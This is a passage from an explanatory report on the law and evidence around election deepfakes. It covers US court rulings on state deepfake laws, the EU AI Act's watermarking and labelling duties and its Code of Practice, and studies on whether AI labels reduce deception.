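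The plaintiffs were the Babylon Bee, again, and Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who wanted to post AI-generated pictures of Governor Josh Green, including one of him holding a sign reading "Free speech is cancelled". Hawaii argued that its law didn't cover satire, since no reasonable viewer would believe satire. But people had repeatedly mistaken the Bee's articles for news, and the state never promised not to prosecute.

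Judge Shanlyn Park largely followed Mendez's reasoning. She found that the law discriminated by content and speaker. It did not openly discriminate by viewpoint, but she expected it to do so in practice, because candidates would not sue over fakes that helped them. At the hearing, the state conceded that the law covered a private message seen by one person. The law also covered anything made with "digital technology", which the legislature had not defined, and Park accepted that this could include minor edits to a photo.

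Hawaii's defense of the law also hurt its case. The state argued that much of what the law restricted was already unprotected defamation, which suggested to Park that existing defamation law might be enough. The state's expert agreed that better media literacy would help people spot deepfakes, and objected mainly that it would cost more than a ban. Park replied that the state may not restrict speech to save money.

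Other states are likely to face the same difficulty as Hawaii. Opponents can call an election deepfake law unnecessary if it covers only defamation and fraud, and can say it punishes protected speech if it covers more. A state can overcome both objections by showing that its law prevents a serious harm that existing law can't, but neither California nor Hawaii produced enough evidence of that. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, called Hawaii's law an overly broad response to the problem.

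In Montana, the authorities had already begun to act on complaints. Accountability in State Government, a political committee, had sent voters mailers that used AI-generated pictures to criticise state legislators' voting records. One set showed candidates with pride flags and pronoun badges, and another showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills from a petrol pump, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026). Some voters might have believed the pictures with flags were real, but hardly anyone would think that of the petrol pump picture.

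Three candidates complained, and the state's campaign regulator opened an investigation. The committee and its treasurer, the former legislator Dan Bartel, sued in May 2026. Shortly before the August hearing, the regulator accepted that the mailers were protected satire, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*. The regulator said he would dismiss the complaints, but the court held that this didn't end the case.

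Judge Susan Watters granted a preliminary injunction on 16 September. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* summarises her reasons, which resemble those in the other two cases. She reasoned that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint, and that although protecting elections is a compelling interest, the law wasn't narrow enough. Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* that the order allowed the committee to run the adverts it had planned for the general election.

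Watters limited the injunction to the committee and Bartel, citing *Trump v. CASA*, a 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court restricted federal judges' power to block a policy for people who haven't sued. Mendez's order likewise protects only the named plaintiffs, even though he found all of AB 2839 unconstitutional. California could in theory still enforce the law against somebody else, who would then cite Mendez's judgment. Park's order contains no such limit.

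### Minnesota's law survives for now

Kohls had less success in Minnesota, where he sued with Mary Franson, a state legislator. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a lower court's refusal to block the state's law while the case continued.

The court held that Kohls lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake in the dispute. He labels his videos as parody, so a reasonable person wouldn't take them for real, which means they aren't deepfakes under Minnesota's definition. Kohls also argued that the law would discourage others from sharing his work, but he had no evidence of this, and users had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times.

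Franson did have standing, because she had shared Musk's post of the video without a label. But she had waited sixteen months to sue over a law she had voted for, and the court held that this delay was reason enough to deny urgent relief. It did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

The same Harris video therefore fell within California's law and outside Minnesota's, partly because California's statute required a specific label that Kohls hadn't used. The Eighth Circuit's reading makes Minnesota's law easier to defend, because satirists can avoid prosecution by using a label they choose themselves. It offers less protection to people who repost a joke after someone else has removed the label.

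### Narrower laws

A law against distributing political fakes regulates speech directly, even though it looks gentler than restricting the technology. Judges distrust governments that decide which political statements are false, and supporters who expected courts to treat election deepfakes like fraud have so far been disappointed. Restricting what AI tools can generate might not do any better. A state that made image generators refuse to depict candidates would still be regulating by content, and it would block satire before anyone had seen it.

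Mendez suggested several narrower laws. The most promising would ban false statements about when, where or how to vote. Such statements are easy to check, and banning them doesn't require officials to judge a political argument. Hawaii already prohibits knowingly publishing false information of this kind. But such a law would cover few deepfakes. It would allow the hospital video, and it might not cover even the Biden robocall, because the call urged people to save their votes without giving a false date or place.

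A second possibility is to punish falsehoods that actually interfere with voting or coerce or intimidate voters. This would bring the law closer to the traditional exceptions, but prosecutors would have to show that a particular fake had affected voters, which is difficult when voting is secret.

States could also let only candidates sue, and only if unprotected false speech had actually harmed them, which would prevent lawsuits by strangers. The candidate in the hospital video could use such a law, but she could probably already sue for defamation. The new law would help her mainly if it offered a faster procedure, but courts are wary of banning speech before they have fully examined it.

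Limiting the law to paid advertisements would spare ordinary users who share jokes. Hawaii's law defined "advertisement" as almost any communication for or against a candidate. The Supreme Court has upheld rules that make political advertisers identify themselves, so a short AI notice on paid adverts might have a better chance than AB 2839 did. Montana's law shows that focusing on campaign material isn't enough by itself. According to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026), it required disclaimers on negative adverts, which invites the objection that it discriminates by viewpoint. A rule for all paid adverts, including flattering ones, would avoid that objection, though Mendez's view of compelled labels would still be an obstacle.

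### How much election deepfakes matter

The case for accepting these legal risks depends on how much damage election deepfakes do, and the evidence of damage in the court cases is modest. Hawaii's experts cited research finding that deepfakes can reduce trust in news on social media and create uncertainty, which "may" affect whether and how people vote. Park noted that the record did not show that the legislature had considered actual examples, and that no study before her supported its claim that deepfakes lead to electoral violence.

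Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined AI content from 2024 elections around the world, using a collection made by the magazine *Wired*. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published their findings that December as *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They found no intent to deceive in half of the cases. Journalists in Venezuela, for instance, used AI-generated presenters to protect themselves from government retaliation. For the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that similar content made without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars each.

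The study doesn't measure how many votes the fakes changed, and its collection of known cases leaves out any fakes that went undetected. Generators have also improved much since 2024. But the finding about cost supports the argument by the plaintiffs' expert in Hawaii that written misinformation can be as convincing as deepfakes and spread as quickly. A law limited to AI doesn't cover those lies, while a ban on false voting information applies equally to an AI clone of a president's voice, a human impressionist and a printed leaflet.

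## The EU's marking and labelling duties

American judges have objected to state laws that make people label election deepfakes. The EU requires much more labelling than those laws did. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake in the course of their work to label it, whatever its subject and whether or not an election is near. The article also requires companies that offer AI generators to put a hidden mark in the output, but neither duty stops anyone from making a deepfake.

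The main guide to the article is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) predicts that national authorities will use the guidelines as their primary reference.

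### What Article 50 requires

Paragraph 1 requires providers of chatbots, voice agents and similar systems to design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI. The duty doesn't apply where this is obvious, an exception the Commission limits to cases that leave almost no doubt, such as a coding assistant available only to professional developers. An AI agent that makes bookings or negotiates for someone must also disclose whom it is acting for. A voice agent that rang an accounts clerk would therefore have to disclose that it is AI at the start of the call. Paragraph 1 probably wouldn't apply if a fraudster typed a script and played the cloned voice over the phone, because a person would be passing on the output.

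Paragraph 2 contains the marking duty. Providers of systems that generate or alter images, audio, video or text must give the output a machine-readable mark and make sure that other people can detect it. A mark without a detector doesn't satisfy the law. As far as is technically feasible, the marking and detection must be:

- effective, so that people can tell the system's output from other content;
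- reliable, meaning accurate under normal conditions;
- robust, meaning still accurate after common alterations and deliberate attacks;
- interoperable, so that detection works whichever provider made the mark.

The marking duty covers harmless content as well as deceptive content. The Commission gives an AI-generated picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower as an example of something that is not a deepfake, so the picture needs no label, but it still needs a mark.

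Providers don't have to mark standard editing or changes that don't alter the substance of the input. The Commission treats spellchecking, translation and removing red-eye from photographs as exempt. Summarising a text, replacing a face or synthesising a particular person's voice is not exempt. Providers don't have to mark computer code.

The mark doesn't identify who made the content. According to the Commission, data protection law means that providers should not process information about the creator in order to mark content. A mark may therefore help show that a video is synthetic, but investigators will need other evidence to find out whose account produced it. That limits how much marking can help in fraud and defamation cases, where the usual difficulty is finding the defendant.

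Paragraph 3 concerns systems that infer people's emotions or categorise them by biometric traits, and has little to do with deepfakes.

Paragraph 4 contains the labelling duty. The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles something "existing" and would falsely seem authentic or truthful to someone. The Commission interprets this definition broadly. A subject counts as existing if it could plausibly exist, so a photorealistic portrait of an invented person can be a deepfake. The maker need not intend to deceive anybody, and the content need not fool an average viewer. It may be enough that children or elderly people would take it for real, if the maker can foresee that they will see it. Minnesota's election law, by contrast, depends on what a reasonable person would believe.

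As a result, the definition covers much content that few people would call fraud. The Commission's examples include a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees and an AI-generated product photograph that makes the product look better than it is.

The disclosure rules are lighter for deepfakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works. The maker still has to disclose the deepfake, but in a way that doesn't hamper people's enjoyment of the work. This partly addresses Judge Mendez's complaint that California's compulsory label would ruin the joke. But the Commission interprets "evidently" strictly, so a clip needs the ordinary label if viewers might be unsure whether it is satire, or if it mixes satire with information. Garina (2026) notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that there is no detailed guidance on what the lighter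 disclosure should look like.

Paragraph 4 also covers AI-generated or AI-altered text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. This text needs no label if a human has reviewed it and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must at least check the facts, not just correct the grammar. The exception applies only to text. A newspaper can run an AI-written report on a minister's speech without a label once an editor has checked it, but it must label an AI-made video of the speech even if an editor has checked that too.

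Under paragraph 5, all this information must be clear, distinguishable from its surroundings and available by the time of first exposure. A notice in the terms of use doesn't count. If people are likely to start watching halfway through, a label at the beginning isn't enough by itself.

Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A small firm with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks at most €60,000, while a company with a turnover of €100 billion risks up to €3 billion.

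### One fabricated video, from generator to feed

Suppose a political consultancy in Vienna uses a commercial video generator to make a clip in which the finance minister tells colleagues he will freeze pensions after the election. He never said this. The consultancy posts the clip on a large social network. Others copy it to a small discussion forum, and a television channel shows it that evening.

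| Actor | Duty under EU law |
|---|---|
| Developer of the underlying model, if it is a separate company | None under Article 50, though the Commission encourages it to build in marking |
| Company offering the video generator (provider) | Give the clip a hidden mark and make a detector available |
| Consultancy (deployer) | Label the clip so that viewers can see it is AI-generated |
| Party that hired the consultancy | Label it only if the party had a say in whether and how to use AI |
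| Large social network | None under Article 50, but it must assess and reduce risks to elections under the Digital Services Act |
| Small forum | None under Article 50, but it must process complaints about illegal content |
| Television channel | None under Article 50, though media law may require a label |
| People who repost the clip | None under Article 50 |

The generator's provider doesn't have to refuse the request or ask what the clip is for. The consultancy employee who typed the prompt has no separate duty.

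Platforms are not deployers when they only carry content that other people made. The Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks and labels and to help people detect AI content, but a platform that strips a mark when a user uploads a video does not break Article 50. Some platforms label AI content anyway. Meta announced its approach to labelling in February 2024, according to *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026).

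The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, partly fills this gap. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks their services create, including risks to elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Article 35(1)(k) of that Act lists prominent markings on realistic fakes as one possible step. This measure is broader than the AI Act's labelling duty because it covers fakes made with any tool, including videos edited by hand. It is also weaker, because a platform might argue that its other measures are adequate. The small forum has no such duty. The minister could complain to it that the clip is defamatory, and the forum would have to disregard any AI label when judging the complaint, since a label doesn't make illegal content legal.

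A retired teacher who made the same clip at home because she dislikes the minister wouldn't have to label it, even if a million voters saw it. The Act exempts "purely personal" use, and the Commission's final guidance lists making deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreading them on social media among its examples. The draft of May 2026 was stricter. As Garina described it, an individual who publicly spread a deepfake about a matter of public interest might still have had to disclose it.

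The draft's reading seems closer to the words of the Act. A video meant to turn voters against a minister isn't purely personal in any ordinary sense, and a court could still reject the Commission's view. But the exemption has a practical benefit, because without it regulators would have to pursue large numbers of ordinary users over clips made for fun. Under the exemption, the only Article 50 duty for the teacher's video falls on the company that supplied the generator.

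### The Code of Practice

Article 50 doesn't specify which kind of mark providers must use. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) drafted as independent experts, provides that detail. The Commission published it on 10 June 2026. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) reports that in July the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, both judged it adequate for showing compliance.

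Providers who sign the Code generally have to use two kinds of mark together, because no single technique meets all four legal requirements. One is digitally signed metadata, which is information stored in the file with a signature that reveals tampering. The other is an imperceptible watermark, a pattern in the picture or sound itself. A screenshot loses the metadata but may preserve the watermark. The news-industry standards body IPTC (2026) says that C2PA, an open standard for recording where a file came from, is the only existing technology that fits the Code's description of signed metadata. Keeping a log or fingerprint of each output is optional.

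Plain text is harder to mark because it has nowhere to store metadata, so the Code's requirements for it are simpler. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic explained how it would mark text from its Claude models and experts rejected claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse.

Signatories must also offer detection tools, generally free of charge. At first, a detector may recognise only one company's watermark, so a journalist with a suspicious clip might have to try several. Faegre Drinker says signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make watermark detection interoperable. Massin (2026) writes in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that Google has already been working with OpenAI, ElevenLabs, Nvidia and others on marking.

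Deployers who sign the Code promise to clearly label deepfakes and public-interest text. They can use an EU icon, which comes in three variants, or their own design if it meets the Code's specifications. Where a visual label is not feasible, as in audio, they must use an equivalent disclaimer. They also commit to training staff and adding missing labels.

The Code is voluntary, but the Commission expects companies that haven't signed it to explain how they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. Signing doesn't prove compliance, but supervisors will concentrate on whether signatories keep to the Code, and may reduce a fine because of it.

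According to the European Commission (2026), the Code had 266 signatories by 18 November 2026. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, with some signing both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, the image-model developer Black Forest Labs and the voice-cloning company Resemble AI. The list doesn't include xAI, Midjourney, Stability AI or ElevenLabs. They may be complying in other ways, and the law binds them whether or not they sign.

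The deployers on the list are respectable organisations, including Lufthansa, Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania, the European Court of Auditors, several Greek news sites and many advertising agencies. Few of them were likely to present a deepfake of a government minister as real.

### Foreign companies, open-source systems and dates

The final guidelines slightly narrow the Act's reach over foreign providers whose systems produce output used in the EU. If a company hasn't offered its system in the EU, incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use there doesn't trigger the duties by itself. The rule for foreign deployers is stricter. The Commission assumes that anyone who posts a deepfake on the globally accessible internet foresees that people in the EU will see it. An American advertising agency may therefore have to label a deepfake video it made for American customers. The law firm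 Reed Smith thinks the duty will be hard to avoid without blocking visitors from the EU.

The marking duty also covers free and open-source systems. Someone who releases a ready-to-run image generator for free is a provider and must build in marking. But the Commission distinguishes complete systems from components, and it treats a model released by itself as a component. A developer who publishes only an open-weight video model therefore has no marking duty, although the Commission encourages marking. A company that builds that model into an app and offers the app under its own name does have the duty. This division makes sense for honest businesses, since the app's maker controls what users receive. It does little about forgers who download the model and run it at home, because they are unlikely to mark their own work.

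The duties have arrived in stages:

- 2 August 2026: Article 50 began to apply, including the labelling duty and the marking duty for new systems.
- 2 December 2026: the marking duty began to apply to systems that were already on the market before August.
- 2 February 2027: signatories of the Code must have interoperable watermark detection in place.

Deepfakes made before 2 August 2026 don't need labels, even if someone reposts them later. Whether text needs a label depends on when it was published.

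National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. They can act on their own initiative or on a complaint, so the minister could report the consultancy. The Commission's AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying model, along with systems built into very large platforms. This role probably covers many of the best-known generators, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, although the Commission calls it limited.

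No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 50 yet, but the marking duty has covered older systems for only a few days. In July, Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026) reported experts' warnings that technical gaps and a lack of common standards could undermine enforcement.

### A light burden on the generator

The EU regulates both the generator and its users, with a light burden on the generator to make the rules on use more likely to work. The company behind the video generator keeps all its capabilities and doesn't have to vet its customers. But its mark could help the television channel check the clip before broadcasting it, the social network add a warning, and a regulator show that the clip is synthetic if the consultancy denies it.

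This was at least partly deliberate. The Commission cites the Act's preamble, which describes the marking and labelling duties as particularly relevant to implementing the Digital Services Act. Marks help the largest platforms find the synthetic content whose risks they have to reduce. Marking also fits Anderljung and Hazell's preference for measures that barely affect lawful users, since a film-maker or comedian loses almost nothing when a file carries an invisible watermark.

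But a deceiver has little reason to label anything. The consultancy wants voters to believe the clip, and a label would defeat that purpose. Someone willing to ignore defamation or fraud law will presumably ignore Article 50 too.

That is a good argument against relying on labels alone, but it is weaker against the hidden mark, which doesn't need the deceiver's cooperation. The generator adds the mark before the consultancy receives the file, so to avoid it the consultancy has to remove it or find a generator that doesn't add one. Some deceivers will do so easily, and how many fail depends on how well marks survive. Casual deceivers, like the retired teacher, may not know the mark is there.

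A breach of the labelling duty is also relatively easy to prove. To win a defamation suit, the minister would have to show damage to his reputation, and in some countries fault as well. A regulator acting under Article 50 needs to show only that the consultancy used AI professionally to make a realistic fake and didn't label it. It doesn't have to prove that anyone believed the clip or that the consultancy meant to mislead. A fine of up to €60,000 could well deter a small firm with clients and a reputation to lose.

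The duty won't deter a propaganda outfit in a country that ignores EU regulators, even though posting the clip on the open internet brings the outfit within the law. The duty also doesn't apply to the teacher. So the people who add labels will mostly be advertisers, broadcasters and companies that never meant to deceive anyone. Their labels have some value, because an AI-made product photograph can mislead a shopper even when the seller considers it ordinary marketing. Against people who do mean to deceive, the EU relies mainly on hidden marks, which someone has to look for, and most platforms have no legal duty to do so.

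### Who has to label in China, India and California

Several other governments do require platforms to check for AI-generated content. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, apply to almost everyone who handles synthetic content. India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. California's AI Transparency Act was due to take effect on the same day as Article 50, and its duties for large platforms were due to follow in January 2027.

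| | Company offering the generator | Person who posts the content | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Hidden mark and detector | Visible label, but only if they made the deepfake professionally | No general duty; the largest must reduce systemic risks |
| China | Hidden mark, plus a visible label on content that could confuse people | Must declare that it is AI-generated | Must check for marks and add a notice |
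| India | Visible label and embedded metadata | Must declare it on large platforms | Large platforms must ask users, verify their answers and label |
| California | Hidden mark, free detector and an optional visible label, for systems with over a million monthly users | No duty | Large platforms must detect standard provenance data and show it to users, from 2027 |

In China, the retired teacher would have to declare her clip. If she didn't, the platform would have to look for the hidden mark. If it found the mark, it would tell viewers that the clip was AI-generated, and if it found only other signs of AI, it would describe the clip as suspected AI content. Chinese platforms also have to verify their users' identities, which makes a duty on ordinary people much easier to enforce but also makes it more dangerous to criticize a minister anonymously.

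Under India's rules, large platforms can lose their protection from liability for users' posts if they knowingly let unlabelled synthetic content through. This gives them a strong reason to be thorough, and they may label genuine footage as synthetic, or remove it, to be safe. That would be a serious mistake if the footage showed a politician saying something he later wanted to deny.

California's approach is probably the easiest to combine with the EU's. It requires platforms to read the provenance data that generators attach and pass it on to users, but not to judge whether a clip is real. It also forbids large platforms from knowingly removing that data. A similar duty in the EU would apply to both the teacher's clip and the consultancy's, without requiring anyone to prove who made either clip or why. It would still miss a clip from a generator that attached no mark.

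## Whether marks and labels reduce deception

Suppose the Viennese consultancy's fake video of the finance minister reaches people who would believe it. A hidden mark helps them only if the generator adds it to the file, it survives editing and uploading, the social network reads it and shows a label, and viewers notice the label and take it seriously.

The table follows 1,000 such viewers through these steps, using invented success rates.

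| Step | Success rate | Viewers still on course to be helped |
|---|---|---|
| The generator marks the video | 85% | 850 |
| The mark survives | 80% | 680 |
| The platform reads it and shows a label | 70% | 476 |
| The viewer notices the label | 60% | 286 |
| The viewer stops believing the video | 50% | 143 |

Together, these rates leave 857 of the 1,000 viewers still believing the video. If every generator marked its output, the number who stop believing it would rise only from 143 to 168. If instead the label convinced everyone who noticed it, the number would double to 286. If the consultancy chose a generator that adds no mark, the system would help nobody unless the platform recognised the fake in some other way.

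### From the generator to the label

Marking by popular generators seems to have improved quickly. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025), an audit of AI image systems, found only two instances of invisible watermarking. In September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, used ten popular tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. Fifteen of the files carried machine-readable signals. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the second count includes metadata as well as watermarks. Neither figure applies to people who run open-weight models at home and don't want their output marked.

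Metadata is easy to lose by accident. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file strip out C2PA credentials, the signed metadata favoured in the EU's Code of Practice. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, most of the original signals were gone. Those that survived were signals that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could read, which include Google's SynthID watermark. This supports the Code's requirement to use a watermark as well as metadata.

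It is easier for a mark to survive an upload than a deliberate attempt to defeat the system. In August 2026 the news site Indicator looked for AI detectors from thirteen companies, found them for six and fooled all but one of them. The test doesn't show how often detectors would fail against ordinary deceivers, who may not try as hard, but it suggests that nobody should treat a detector's answer as final.

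Platforms often miss marks on AI-generated content. Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools for an audit it published in March 2026. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded their 17 files that September and checked for labels a day later.

| Platform | Share labelled, Indicator | Share labelled, Rijsbosch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 14 of 17 (82%) |
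| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |

Instagram's apparent jump may be due in large part to the different mix of files, and 17 uploads from one account on one day are a small sample. Together, the four platforms in the September test labeled 36 of 59 uploads.

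Some of the failures are due to incompatibility. IPTC explains that in the March audit Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed, because those three weren't checking the metadata field that Meta uses. By September TikTok did label a Meta AI image, but it missed both OpenAI files, which carried C2PA credentials and a watermark. YouTube also missed OpenAI's video, but it labelled one from the video generator Luma that had no machine-readable signal, presumably using an internal detector it introduced in May.

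Uploading untouched files is an easy test of platform labelling. To see what happens to other people's posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues also searched the four platforms for terms such as "war", "flood" and "trump", and examined 400 of the results by hand. They found 43 deepfakes, and only 14 carried a platform's AI label. Deepfakes in their wider sample had a median of 160,000 views.

The lower rate has several possible causes. Some uploaders may have removed the marks or used tools that don't add them, and some posts may be older than the platforms' labelling systems. The study also predates 2 December, when the EU's marking duty began to apply to generators already on the market. The researchers counted only posts with clear signs of fabrication, so they probably missed the best fakes. Labels might be rarer among those fakes, or more common, since five posts in which the researchers found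 no clear signs carried a label.

### Noticing a label and believing it

Viewers may not see a label even when a platform applies one. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that Instagram showed only 60% of its AI labels directly and YouTube 82%; viewers had to open a description to see the rest. Other labels depend on the uploader. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) followed one AI-generated image with C2PA credentials across several platforms. LinkedIn displayed the credentials automatically, but Facebook, Instagram and TikTok showed the label only after the user had opted in, which the consultancy would not do.

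People who see a label may not take it in. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real photograph or a similar AI image, sometimes with a credit or label. Participants recalled the picture's source poorly, and many believed the real photograph was AI-generated. Labels did little to correct these mistakes. The least well measured step is probably how many people notice a small label while scrolling through a feed.

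The evidence on belief is much better. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts containing misleading AI images that had actually circulated. In two experiments, labels reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. These effects are modest compared with how much people's answers typically vary, which is what a standard deviation measures. Labels had smaller effects on people's stated willingness to share the posts, reducing it by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations.

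In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, while "manipulated" reduced it by 0.27. Labels that mentioned only AI also had little effect on whether people said they would engage with a post. This raises a difficulty for the EU's labelling duty, which concerns how content was made and not whether it is misleading.

More troublingly, people may accept a label and still be influenced by the content. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, using a fake video of a fictional local official admitting to taking a bribe. Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others saw a version in which background noise drowned out the confession.

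In the second of the three experiments, 87% of people who saw the fake video without a warning judged the official guilty because of it, compared with 47% of those who saw the specific warning. Among people who couldn't hear the confession, the figure was 10%, so the warning removed roughly half of the video's influence. In the first experiment, 52 people who had read the warning agreed that the video was fake, but 28 of them still relied on it to conclude that he was guilty. A third experiment, with an AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, had similar results.

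These experiments were small, and only 34 people in the second one saw the fake after the specific warning. As Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge, the official was also fictional, so some participants may have treated him as guilty within the story, as a cinema audience would. Viewers might find it easier to dismiss a fake of a real minister, who has a record and a chance to reply.

The basic result has held up in larger samples, though still with invented characters. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 1,250 people, in which a deepfake witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. A warning weakened viewers' belief that he was guilty, but they still believed it more than people who had never seen the video. Spearing and colleagues suggest that rejecting the accusation leaves a gap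 in the story, and that people prefer a doubtful explanation to none. Their warning appeared by itself for at least five seconds, so a label in the corner of a post would probably have less effect.

Labels don't seem to make arguments less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Telling people that an AI had written the message did not significantly change how much it persuaded them. This isn't necessarily a failure, since the quality of an argument for paying athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it. But a video of a minister speaking is evidence only if the minister said those words.

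Rough measured figures suggest that labels currently prevent only a small part of the deception they are meant to address. If platforms label a third of risky deepfakes and a warning removes half of a fake's influence, labels remove about a sixth of the total influence. The true figure is probably lower, because this estimate assumes that every viewer notices every label and that labels work as well as the laboratory warnings. The estimate also combines results from different videos and different people, and it counts posts instead of views.

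### Side effects on other content

When some fakes carry labels, people may assume that anything unlabelled is real. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested for this among 877 German Instagram users, who each saw six real and six AI-made or AI-altered images. In two of the three groups, half of the AI images had labels. The labels made the images that carried them seem less authentic, by about 0.27 standard deviations. They also made unlabelled images seem more authentic, by about a fifth as much.

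On those figures, labelling would do more harm than good only if there were more than five unlabelled fakes for every labelled one. Rijsbosch and colleagues found about two. Labelling therefore does more good than harm, provided the extra trust people place in unlabelled images doesn't grow as labels become more common. Some of that extra trust is also warranted, because it goes to real photographs.

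Labelling some items can make unlabelled ones seem more credible, and explaining how the labels work may not prevent this. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier research on credibility warnings in which the effect persisted after researchers had explained the labelling policy.

Another side effect is that people tend to read "AI-generated" as "false". *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,354 people from the US and the EU judged 24 social media posts. The posts paired true or false claims with real photographs or AI images. Labels made people slightly better at rejecting false claims with AI images, but people also rejected more true claims with AI images and believed more false claims with real photographs. Overall, they became very slightly worse at telling true from false.

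That experiment had equal numbers of each kind of post, which is unlikely in a real feed. If most AI images in a feed accompany falsehoods, treating the label as a warning is a sensible shortcut. It becomes less sensible as charities, shops and newspapers use AI for ordinary illustration. Treating the label as a warning also helps anyone who attaches a false caption to a genuine photograph, because the AI Act doesn't require a label on it.

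Not every study finds that labels have the intended effect. The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 participants in which AI labels on science posts could make misinformation seem more credible and accurate information less credible. This result conflicts with most of the research on images and would be an unwise basis for policy, but it is a reason to test labels on the kind of content they will appear on.

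### The liar's dividend

Suppose the finance minister really did promise to freeze pensions, and someone recorded him. He can still claim that the recording is a deepfake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit he gets from this lie the "liar's dividend". They argued in 2019 that it would grow as the public learned about deepfakes, because a denial is more plausible when people know that convincing fakes exist. If they are right, campaigns to warn people about deepfakes also make these lies easier to believe.

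Political scientists tested such denials in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about, or in some cases watched, a real scandal over a politician's remarks. Some then read a statement from the politician dismissing the story as fake. Depending on the version, the politician either stressed that nobody can know what is true any more or blamed their opponents.

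The lie raised support for the politician when used against written reports, by 0.17 standard deviations in the version about uncertainty and 0.21 in the version about opponents. In one experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from 44% to 32–34%. The lie also won more support than an apology, and even some supporters of the other party became less hostile. A further experiment showed that fact-checking could eliminate the gain in support.

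The lie mostly failed against video. Only one of four tests found an increase in support, and that was for the version that blamed opponents. This result may no longer hold, because the data date from 2022 or earlier, before convincing video generators were widely available. In the first experiment, 22% of participants had never heard of deepfakes. Viewers in 2026 have much better reasons to doubt a video.

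The experiments also don't fully explain why the lie works. In some, it did not clearly reduce belief that the scandal had happened, although in one with a clearer question, belief fell from 44% to about 36%. Perhaps some voters like a politician who fights back. Trust in the media was already low, and a single false denial did not reduce it.

Clark and Lewandowsky's results support Chesney and Citron's argument more directly. Their study included a genuine video of the bribery confession, played by an actor. Participants who first read a general warning that deepfakes exist became less sure that the official was guilty, though the warning didn't significantly increase their belief that the video was fake. A false warning that this specific video was fake cut the share who judged him guilty because of the video from 90% to 66%. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend giving no general warnings and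 labelling a video as fake only when it certainly is.

Their advice is hard to reconcile with demands that platforms label more. A platform that labels whatever its software finds suspicious will catch more fakes, but the minister may be able to cite one of its mistakes in his defence. A label based on a watermark or signed metadata is much safer than one based on a detector's guess. YouTube lets creators remove labels added by its internal detector, but not those based on more reliable signals. This protects creators from false labels, but it also lets deceivers remove correct ones.

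### Marks as evidence

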